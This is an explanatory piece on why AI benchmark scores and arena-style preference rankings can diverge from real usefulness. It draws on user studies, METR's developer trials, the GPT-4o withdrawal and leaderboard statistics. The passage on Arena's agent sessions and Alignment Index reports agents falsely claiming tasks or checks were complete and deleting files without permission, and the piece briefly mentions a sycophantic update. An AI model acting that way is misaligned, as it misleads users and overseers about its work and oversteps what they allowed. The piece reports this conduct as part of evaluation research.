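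Personal advice may contain nothing that a user can look up, and she may discover a mistake only after following the advice. The Claude users who regretted sending a message had approved of it when they sent it. An arena voter usually decides within minutes of reading an answer, before she can find out whether the advice works.

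## Enjoyment, perceived help and real usefulness

An arena voter reads two answers and votes, but someone who works with a model has time to find its mistakes, rephrase her questions, learn what it is good at, or lose patience with it. All of this affects how much she gets done, so the model that writes the better first answer is not always the more useful one.

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly at the first attempt and model B answers 60%. A's mistakes sound plausible and the user notices only 20% of them, while B's are obvious and she notices 80%. Whenever she notices a mistake she asks again, and the second answer is right as often as the first. If p is the accuracy of a first answer and d is the share of mistakes she notices, the share of questions she ends up getting right is

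p + (1 − p) × d × p.

The user ends up with the right answer to 74% of her questions with A and 79% with B. But she has to ask again on 32% of questions with B and only 6% with A, so she may well enjoy A more and think it more helpful. A would then rank higher both on a benchmark and in her own opinion, although she gets more right answers with B.

### Five tasks with four early models

The crossword experiment by Lee and colleagues was one of five that together produced records of 1,015 sessions. Three of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had trained two of them, TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage, to follow instructions. The third, Davinci, was a large model without that training, as was AI21 Labs' Jumbo.

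In the question-answering task, 342 online workers took quizzes of multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each worker had one model's help on half the questions and none on the other half. The table shows the results for the questions with help and the workers' ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Correct answers | Queries per question | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.78 | 4.60 |
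| Jumbo | 54% | 2.32 | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 2.57 | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48% | 2.66 | 3.52 |

Users answered the most questions correctly with the model they rated most helpful. Jumbo, however, ranked second by correct answers and last by helpfulness. Users rated TextBabbage significantly more helpful than Jumbo, although they did about equally well with either. The differences in accuracy among the lower three models were not statistically significant.

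Lee and colleagues also gave the models the same questions with no user involved. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate model alone, yet its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best results. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate model alone and Jumbo the least, but people did better with Jumbo. The researchers suggest that users may have looked up relevant facts instead of asking for the answer. Such reversals were in the minority, and each subject had only six questions, so a few unusual questions could have caused them.

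Over the course of a quiz, users also phrased fewer of their prompts as questions and more often included the possible answers, especially with TextBabbage. One person found that Davinci did better with the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", than with a question. A benchmark gives every model the same prompt, so it doesn't measure how much users gain by learning how to prompt a particular model, or how much effort that takes.

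### Fluent answers and wrong letters

In the crossword task, 350 workers each spent about half an hour on one of five puzzles with one model. TextBabbage ranked last by letters solved, but users rated it above Davinci and Jumbo.

The evidence for both halves of that reversal is weak. The differences in letters solved between TextBabbage's users and those of Davinci and Jumbo were not significant, and neither were TextBabbage's leads in helpfulness. Its lead in enjoyment was about one standard error over Davinci and just under two over Jumbo.

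The models differed much more clearly in how their answers read. On five-point scales, users rated TextBabbage 3.14 for fluency, compared with 2.26 for Davinci and 2.30 for Jumbo. They also found it significantly easier to use, but they did not solve more of the puzzle with it. This is probably because its training to follow instructions made its answers clear and direct, while its small size limited its factual knowledge. When asked who won the 2018 World Cup, it named the United States, which had not qualified.

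Fluency may also have influenced how helpful people found a model, although the survey asked them to judge helpfulness "independent of its fluency". Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but they got significantly more letters right with it on only one. On another, a puzzle from the New York Times, they did significantly worse with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook confident, well-written misinformation for help. They add that crosswords offer some protection against this, because a wrong word often doesn't fit the letters that cross it.

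TextDavinci still came first overall on letters, helpfulness, ease and enjoyment, so the same model led both the quality and preference rankings. People mostly enjoyed the model that helped them most, but one Davinci user thought the task might be less fun if the model supplied all the answers. Some people stopped asking for help after a few wrong replies, while others kept rewording their prompts for the full half hour. A model's average result therefore includes people who had largely stopped using it.

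### Summaries, conversations and metaphors

The summarization task produced stronger evidence of a reversal than the crosswords did. In 80 sessions, users corrected ten model-written summaries of news articles, and a separate group of workers judged the original summaries for 100 of the articles. They found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. But users changed TextBabbage's summaries by an average of 16.3 words, compared with 12.4 for TextDavinci's. Both differences were significant.

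TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles. Copying is a safe way to avoid false statements, but it doesn't necessarily produce the summary a person wants. Users lengthened TextBabbage's summaries from 20 words to 33 on average, and TextDavinci's from 18 to 25. The models received each user's earlier corrections as examples. As a session went on, users had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more, which suggests that TextDavinci was better at learning what they wanted. Judges who saw one summary at a time could not have observed this trend.

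In the dialogue task, 189 workers chatted with a model about everyday social situations and marked its individual responses. TextDavinci did best on most qualities. Users found 94% of its responses sensible, compared with 89% of Davinci's, and felt an emotional connection or social understanding in 37%, compared with 24%. Davinci's responses were more often specific to what the user had said, at 92% compared with 83%. Users marked 9% of each model's responses as making them not want to talk to the chatbot again.

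The researchers' explanation is that specific replies made up for Davinci's other faults. In their samples, when the user mentioned having a cat, TextDavinci asked for the cat's name all five times. Davinci's five replies varied more and included a question about the kind of cat, but one was the irrelevant statement "This sentence is false."

The tie is weak evidence about what people like, though, because that question only records responses bad enough to put someone off. All four models scored between 87% and 91% on it. When users rated their willingness to chat again after a whole conversation, TextDavinci averaged 4.09 out of 5 and Davinci 3.80. This difference was not significant either, so the two measures are consistent with users being indifferent or moderately preferring TextDavinci.

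In the last task, 32 workers wrote metaphorical sentences with a model's suggestions in ten-minute sessions. They were most satisfied with the sentences they wrote with TextDavinci, but outside judges gave the highest marks to those written with Davinci (88%, against 78% for TextDavinci). Workers using Davinci also accepted the most suggestions and were the most willing to use their model again. None of the differences in the survey or the judges' marks was statistically significant, so a larger experiment would have to test whether workers and judges really rank the models differently.

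Across the five tasks, TextDavinci was usually the best or close to the best, whoever was judging. The well-supported disagreements involved TextBabbage, a small model that wrote clearly and copied faithfully. Companies now train nearly all their chat models to follow instructions, so comparisons between models with and without that training have become rare, but models can still differ in how well they write and how much they know.

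### What programmers feel and what they finish

Programming allows a better test of usefulness because researchers can time people or count the tasks they complete. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people write code with help from one of seven models, either through suggestions in the editor or in a chat window. With both forms of help, models with better benchmark scores generally made programmers more productive, but the gains were not proportional to the scores.

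A benchmark can put models in a useful order and still mislead a buyer about how much more a better model will help. If one model solves twice as many benchmark problems as another, a programmer using it will not necessarily finish twice as much work, because she can write the easy parts herself and has to read whatever the model produces. Two models with very different scores may therefore save her nearly the same amount of time.

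Mozannar and colleagues also found that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. This is a more serious problem for preference rankings than for benchmarks. A programmer can accept a suggestion because it looks right, then spend longer correcting it than writing the code would have taken. The same mistake is possible in Copilot Arena, where programmers voted within seconds, before they knew whether the code would run.

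The best-known measurement of the gap between how much AI seems to help and how much it does comes from the research organization METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues asked 16 developers to list real tasks from large software projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude models from early 2025.

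The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the model's output. Reviewing code may feel easier than writing it, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time. Most of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been mistaken, or they may have thought easier work was worth a delay, in which case their preference was reasonable even though their estimate of the time was wrong.

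The trial compared using AI with not using it, rather than one model with another, so it can't show that developers would rank models in the wrong order. Their ranking would be wrong only if they overestimated some models' help more than others', for example that of models that need less typing or write more confident explanations. But the trial does show that experienced people can misjudge even the direction of a fairly large effect on their own work, and differences between leading models are probably smaller than that effect.

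The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

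METR thinks both figures understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those were probably tasks where it helped most. Their reluctance makes the experiment harder to repeat. It is also good evidence that they like working with AI, but the 2025 result is a reason not to treat it as a measure of how much time they save.

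### The protests over GPT-4o

People who use one model for months can become attached to it, and neither benchmarks nor votes between unnamed models can measure that attachment. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested online. Some complained that the new model was colder or gave shorter answers, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

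GPT-5 had entered LMArena's text ranking in first place, so the protesters disagreed with the preference ranking as well as with the benchmarks. One reason may be that they and the Arena voters were judging different things. LMArena tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, while ChatGPT chose automatically between a fast version and a slower one that reasoned first. That switch was broken for part of the first day, which Altman said had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Arena voters also had no shared history with either model and would lose nothing if one were withdrawn.

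The protests show that some people strongly preferred GPT-4o, but not how many. People who were content with GPT-5 or hadn't noticed the change had no reason to post. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and it removed the model from ChatGPT again the following month. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure probably understates the model's appeal, since only subscribers could choose it and they had to select it from a menu.

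Votes don't record how strong a preference is, so a ranking can hide a small group of users who strongly prefer the losing model. If 95% of users like GPT-5 a little better and 5% are distressed to lose GPT-4o, GPT-5 wins easily, although keeping both models might make users better off overall. A ranking leaves out that option because it only places one model above the other.

It is also unclear what the protesters preferred. They may have liked GPT-4o's warmth, which a new user would notice too. They may have learned how to work with it, as people in the question-answering experiment learned how to phrase their prompts, and found that knowledge less useful with a new model. Or they may have objected to losing something without warning, as people often do even when the replacement is as good. One could separate these explanations by randomly assigning new users to one of the two models for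 several months, then switching half of each group to the other. If people objected about equally to losing either model, the cause would be the loss itself or having to adjust to a different model, not GPT-4o's personality.

The strong attachment of people who missed GPT-4o is evidence that they preferred it, but only weak evidence that it was good for them. Enjoyment and comfort are real benefits. However, OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to the same model in April, and users have difficulty telling support from sycophancy.

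### Measuring long agent sessions

An agent may work for an hour, run dozens of commands and hand over a folder of files. In one week in 2026, sessions in Arena's Agent Mode averaged about 16.5 tool uses, such as running a command or searching the web, and 8% ended with at least a million tokens of text for the model to read. One vote on such a session does not show whether the agent misunderstood the request, wrote faulty code or recovered well from an early mistake. A user who compares two agents also has to supervise two long jobs instead of one.

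*Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each vote compared two unnamed agents run under matched conditions. The resulting ranking showed striking reversals compared with rankings from fixed benchmarks. The tasks included vague instructions and requests with no single right result, which benchmarks tend to avoid because they are hard to score automatically. The platform also records agents' particular abilities and behaviour, because a vote alone does not explain why one agent won.

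Agent Mode, which opened on 4 June 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), gives each user a single agent, assigned at random, and observes what happens. For each signal, such as whether the user confirms that a task is done,

net improvement = average result with the model − average result over all models.

Suppose users confirm success on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks with three models. The average is 60%, so the net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model arrives with 80%, the average rises to 65% and the first model's score falls to +5, although its work has not changed. A falling score therefore doesn't show that a model has got worse. If users' standards rise over time, as they did among Arena's voters, the effect largely cancels out because it applies to all the models in use at that time.

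The headline score is now the unweighted average of four signals, which Arena (2026) lists in its guide to Agent Mode: task completion, praise against complaints, the response to corrections, and recovery from failed commands. Arena has dropped a fifth signal, which tracked attempts to use tools that did not exist. Three-quarters of the score now depends on users' reactions, up from three-fifths, so the index is closer to a preference ranking than it was in June.

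Random assignment makes whole sessions comparable, but two of the signals use only the parts of sessions where something went wrong. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks, ten of which are hard. Agent A fails only the ten hard tasks and fixes four of them after a correction, a correction success rate of 40%. Agent B fails the same ten and 30 easy ones, then fixes two hard and 24 easy ones after corrections, a rate of 65%. B looks better at responding to corrections, even though it leaves 14 tasks unfinished and A leaves six. The other signals should partly make up for this, since B's users would probably complain more.

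The signals can also put strong models in different orders. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 entries and more than a million sessions on 22 November, counting some models several times at different reasoning settings. Some of the leading entries were:

| Model and setting | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
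| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | 1,298 | $13.43 |

Fable led Sonnet by 158 points on the index but trailed it by 8 on task completion. Its lead must therefore come from the other three signals, which are praise, corrections and failed commands. A customer who cares only about whether the job gets done has little reason to pay four times as much for Fable, at least for jobs like those on Arena. Someone who spends all day directing an agent may value the smoother process. Median cost reflects the length of sessions, which list prices do not, because some models with low prices take more steps or need more messages before the user is satisfied.

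Even confirmed success is the user's opinion, and it often depends on what the agent tells her. One of the problems Arena found in its sessions in June was an agent leaving part of a job undone and presenting the result as complete. A user who believes the agent may click "approve" and praise it, which raises two of the four signals. She may not find the missing part until long after the session ends.

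In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for failures of this kind. It counts actions beyond what the user requested or allowed, statements attributed to the user that contradict the evidence, and false claims that a task is complete. Arena (2026) compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations generally did better. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks.

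GPT-6.1 Sol was among the highest-scoring models on the Alignment Index, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the November coding ranking, Opus was second, but GPT-6.1 Sol was only 13th at its best setting. The two lists are not strictly comparable because their dates and tasks differ. But a user choosing an agent to work unattended on her files may reasonably prefer one that does somewhat less and accurately reports what it did.

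## Differences between people

A preference ranking averages the choices of many people, so it can misrepresent the preferences of a large share of them. Suppose 60% of voters rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Each model then gets 60% of the votes against every model after it in the alphabet, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks them from A to F. This is the majority's order, and it puts the three models the minority likes least at the top and the minority's favourite at the bottom.

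This example comes from *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, which compares it with a second invented electorate of ten equal groups. The votes on each pair again split 60 to 40 in the same direction, so the ranking is the same. But in the second electorate, every voter's favourite is A, B or C, and everyone ranks F fourth. The top three therefore serve everyone there, whereas they fail 40% of voters in the first electorate. An arena would need several votes from the same person to tell the electorates apart, because the vote totals for each pair are identical.

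A benchmark that ranked the models from F to A would seem to contradict human preferences, although it would match the minority's preferences exactly. A quality score and a preference ranking can therefore differ because groups of users disagree with each other.

### Age, ethnicity and politics in the HUMAINE study

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measured how much preferences differ between groups of people. Its study, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six.

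They then chose a winner or a tie on five questions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The study covered 28 models and collected 119,890 judgements. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and supplied them for this study. The company stands to gain if developers decide that votes from anonymous visitors are not enough. It has released the data, so others can check the results.

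Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Unrelated rankings would differ by about nine places on average, so the age groups still agreed on much of the order. Some models' ranks varied more with age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and second among Britons in the younger group but tenth among those in the older one.

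Some of these shifts would occur by chance even if every group had the same tastes, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. But the researchers collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons from each group, so chance should affect the results for age, ethnicity and politics to a similar extent. Chance therefore doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two.

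The ranking also depended on what people were asked to judge. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and adapting to the conversation. Magistral Medium ranked second on adapting to the conversation, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust and safety. The paper's results list Gemini first on communication style, but its discussion lists DeepSeek V3 first.

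Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. The many ties on trust and safety may be because 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, which seldom test a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues suggest comparing models on safety with conversations designed for that purpose. Older people found it harder to choose on task performance, with 39% ties among those aged 55 and over and 32% among those under 35.

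### Personal rankings and noise

Differences between individuals could be much larger than differences between age groups. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes, using a 2023 log that covered 20 models. The average Spearman correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry and 0.43 with Elo, Arena's earlier rating system. They conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

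However, a personal ranking based on few votes is noisy, and noise lowers its correlation with any other ranking. This effect is called attenuation. If the errors in two measurements are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

R is the reliability of a measurement, the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than error. It runs from 0 to 1. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a reasonable guide for rank correlations.

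The 115 users sent an average of 59 prompts each. With two models per vote and 20 models in total, each user saw a given model about six times. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 points, so its reliability is roughly 15² / (15² + 20²), or 0.36. The overall ranking uses so many votes that its reliability is close to 1. More exact figures appear below, and the last column gives the correlation to expect if a user has exactly the same tastes as everyone else.

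| Votes by the user | Votes per model | Reliability | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

These figures are for the least active, average and most active users. On these assumptions, the observed 0.43 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.43/0.59, or 0.73. The true figure could be higher, because a few very active users raise the average number of votes and most people cast fewer than that. If the models' win rates had a standard deviation of only 10 points, identical tastes would produce a correlation of about 0.44 for a user with 59 votes. The Elo result is therefore compatible with anything from moderate differences in taste to almost none.

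The Bradley-Terry result is harder to explain. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated each user's Elo ratings only from that user's votes, starting every model at the same rating. They argue that Elo smooths individual preferences towards the overall ranking, while Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to them. But smoothing would pull the models towards a tie, not towards everyone else's order, so the correlation of 0.43 must come from the user's own votes.

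Bradley-Terry is unreliable with such small samples. If a user has never voted against a model, raising the model's strength always makes her votes more probable, so its estimated strength has no finite value. A model that won its only vote can therefore end up at the top of her ranking. Elo limits each vote's effect to 32 points. But this instability seems unlikely to remove nearly all the agreement found using Elo on the same votes, so the 0.04 figure may partly reflect an error in the calculation.

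To guard against noise, Gârbacea and colleagues set the 25-vote minimum, left out models a user had never seen, and calculated confidence intervals for the average correlations. The interval for Elo was narrow, from 0.39 to 0.48, but this shows only that they measured the average precisely. Noise in each personal ranking lowers that average however many users they include. A better check would be to split each person's votes in half and calculate a ranking from each half. If a person's two rankings agreed with each other no better than with other people's, there would be no sign of personal taste.

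They also tried to predict users' model ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, the predictions had 35% less error than the average ratings, and for Bradley-Terry ratings, 12% less. Both figures come from only 18 users. The researchers had also used those users to choose the prediction program's design, which probably made the program look better than it is.

### What a personal choice of model is worth

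Even when two people have different favourites, they may lose little by using the same model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* uses 128,317 English-language Arena votes to estimate this loss. It fits a formula for how people weigh accuracy, style and the model itself, then simulates users with different tastes. Gemini 2.5 Pro suits the average user best, but for 53% of simulated users, another of the ten models is best. The next table shows how often simulated users would prefer each alternative over Gemini's ordinary answer.

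| What users get | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| The model that best suits each user | 55% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 votes | 53% |
| The best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| The best of ten models' answers for each user | 65% |
| The best of ten Gemini answers for each user | 61% |
| One Gemini answer, with instructions describing the user's tastes | 68% |

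More than half the users prefer a model other than the overall winner, but giving everyone their favourite beats giving everyone the overall winner only 55% of the time. The overall winner can therefore be nearly as good for most people even when their own rankings differ from the overall one. Choosing among ten finished answers gains much more, but most of that gain remains when Gemini writes all ten.

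Telling Gemini what the user likes works at least as well as choosing among ten models. This suggests that much of the disagreement between people is about default style, which a user can change without switching models. But links account for 42% of the gain from instructions, and the formula credits links whether or not they work. If links had no value, the win rate would fall from 68% to 61%.

These are predictions from old votes, and nobody has tested them on new ones. The data also can't show how much of the variation lasts. Someone who wants a table today may want plain prose tomorrow, and the formula would count this as a difference in taste between two users. If much of the variation is temporary, learning a person's tastes would help less than these predictions suggest.

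### Agreement on capability, disagreement on style

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary study of votes from the same periods, estimates which features people agree about. For each feature, it estimates the average effect on users' choices and the standard deviation of that effect across users. The averages and standard deviations below are on a log-odds scale. The last column gives the share of users who would dislike the feature on an average prompt, if tastes follow a normal distribution.

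| Feature | Average effect | Standard deviation | Users who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more points on a capability index | 0.34 | 0.08 | Almost none |
| Bold text | 0.10 | 0.68 | 44% |
| A table | 0.21 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Emoji | 0.09 | 1.18 | 47% |

People broadly agree that a more capable model is better, but almost as many dislike emoji as like them. *The Value of Personalization* similarly finds that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji. The two studies use largely the same votes, so their agreement is a check on the method rather than independent evidence.

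These results help explain why an overall preference ranking can follow benchmarks fairly well even if individuals differ, because opposite tastes in emoji and bold text largely cancel out over many votes. One person's ranking should therefore tend to follow benchmarks less closely than the overall ranking, even without noise.

The value of a capability depends on the request. Caoui found that higher scores on coding benchmarks helped a model on mathematics and programming prompts, but hurt it on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and information. He attributes 61% of the average user's gain from new models between 2024 and 2025 to better capability. For coding, the share is 71%. His main analysis counts response length purely as style, so capability's share could be larger.

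People also differ when asked directly how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short statements on this question by people in 75 countries. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the statements, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. Of the 15% of people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against.

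Even truthfulness meant different things to different people. Some wanted citations or expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views that they thought models suppressed. In one conversation from the same project, a user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. So two people who both say they want the truth may vote for opposite answers.

These percentages are rough. A person who didn't mention a value may have taken it for granted, and two people who sorted the same statements agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Many participants also attached conditions that a single vote can't record, such as wanting a model to sound human only when asked.

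### Reweighting and separate rankings

If an arena's voters differ from the people who will use a model, researchers can reweight the votes. Suppose 60% of younger voters and 45% of older voters prefer model A to model B. On an arena where 80% of voters are young, A gets 57% of the votes. In a population where only 30% are young, it would get 49.5%, so B would be slightly ahead.

HUMAINE makes this correction with census data. For each model it estimates an overall strength and an adjustment for every group, then calculates

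population strength = overall strength + (age average + ethnicity average + politics average) / √3.

Each average weights the groups' adjustments by their shares of the population. Because each group's adjustment starts near zero and moves only as far as the data justify, a few unusual votes cannot change it much. Reweighting needs information about voters that anonymous arenas usually lack, and it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. It also wouldn't help the minority in the 60–40 electorate, which was already represented in the right proportion.

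Separate rankings would help people who want different things from a language model. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes by the topic of the prompt and built a website where users choose topics, weight them and see the resulting ranking. Programming and related subjects made up about 30% of the prompts, so someone who never writes code might want to exclude them. Users could also exclude the more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", for which voters still picked a winner in 79% of comparisons.

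For most topics, rankings were similar to the overall ranking. Spearman's correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for home maintenance and server administration, but only 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

Dividing votes among topics makes each ranking noisier, just as dividing them among people does. With 53 topics and 53 models, each model has an average of about 100 votes per topic, including ties. But some topics still reached 0.93, so noise alone probably doesn't explain data processing's 0.60, unless that topic had far fewer votes.

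A separate ranking for political questions may still combine groups with opposing preferences. When one answer took a side and the other presented several views, voters preferred the one that took a side 54% of the time (95% interval 44% to 65%). With only 81 such comparisons, this result doesn't show a clear preference either way. It could mean that most people had no strong view, or that each answer appealed to a different group.

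A ranking based only on one user's votes would have the least data of all. It works better to start each user with the overall ranking and adjust it as they vote, as the simulation that learned tastes from 40 votes did. A new user then sees the average order instead of one based on two or three lucky wins.

### Rankings that no large group would reject

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single public ranking but require it to be locally stable, a condition borrowed from the theory of committee elections. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, at most a share 1/k of users prefer any given model outside the top k to every model in the top k.

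In the 60–40 electorate, the usual ranking breaks this rule at the top three because 40% of voters, more than the limit of a third, prefer F to A, B and C. The order A, F, B, C, D, E satisfies the rule because each voter's favourite is in the top two, but it puts the majority's least favourite model second. Such a list is useful to someone who plans to try the first few models and keep the best, but misleading to someone who reads it as a ranking from best to worst.

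To see whether this matters in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters based on Arena data for 20 models. They assumed that people fall into 20 groups, one for each of the largest prompt categories, and that each group's tastes centre on the ranking for its category. The Bradley-Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four and top five models when members of a group had very similar tastes, but never when tastes within groups varied widely. The result depends on treating prompt categories as groups of people, although the same person may write prompts in several categories.

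The researchers' own two methods satisfied the rule in every simulation. But the mathematical guarantee for one of them allows a dissatisfied group to be up to 64 times the normal limit, so it rules out nothing when there are 20 models. Both methods need many comparisons from each user and must choose each pair based on that user's earlier answers, while the Arena logs that Caoui used contain only about 1.5 votes per user or session.

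## How competition for rank distorts both rankings

Differences in taste, style and attention would make the two rankings differ even if no developer cared about its rank. But developers compete for a high rank because it brings customers and publicity, and they can gain places without making a more useful model. One way, selection, is to test many variants of a model and publish the one with the best score, although it may only be the luckiest. Another, tuning, is to train a model to produce whatever the ranking rewards. A lucky model's score tends to fall when someone tests it again, whereas a tuned model keeps its score on that ranking but may be no better at anything else.

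### Choosing the luckiest variant

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants in an arena and keeps the one with the highest rating. After about 1,200 decisive votes per variant, each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen variant's rating will be about 15 points too high.

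| Equally good variants | Overstatement with 1,200 votes each | Overstatement with 4,800 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

If the arena collected another 1,200 votes on the best of the ten and pooled them with the old ones, the expected overstatement would fall from 15 points to about 8, and counting only the new votes would remove it.

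If the variants differ in strength, much of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true strengths of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best variant will be rated about 34 points above the average. Real differences account for 400/500 of the variance, so about 27 of those points are real and 7 are luck. Finding a variant that voters like better is a legitimate use of testing, but a rival that could test only one variant could not do the same.

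### Luck at the top of benchmark leaderboards

Benchmark leaderboards overstate their leaders even when each developer submits one model, because the leader is selected for having the highest of many uncertain scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. Using a form of the bootstrap, they ranked the models on a smaller random draw of a benchmark's tasks and measured how far the winner's score on that draw exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They averaged this excess over thousands of draws, then scaled it down because a smaller set of tasks gives noisier scores.

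| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Corrected score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the leading group, meaning the benchmark could not reliably rank those models against each other. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across the 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck.

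The correction of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.8 points for 79% on 500 tasks, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. An easy set of tasks therefore raises all their scores together and changes their order less. Some entries are also closely related, such as the two tied leaders, which both used Claude 4.5 Opus with different agent software.

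Xu and colleagues checked the method by picking winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winners' scores were 2.38 points too high on average before the correction and 0.73 points off after it. Halving the overstatement would take about four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret would not help, because the error comes from having too few of them.

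### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, researchers from Cohere and several universities and institutes accused Chatbot Arena of giving a few large developers unfair advantages. The company competes on Arena, and the researchers disclose that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than rivals' models. They examined about 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

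The researchers' main complaint was that developers could test many unnamed variants at once and publish the score of only one. To count the variants, the researchers asked unnamed models on the site who had made them. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so the counts may be wrong. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

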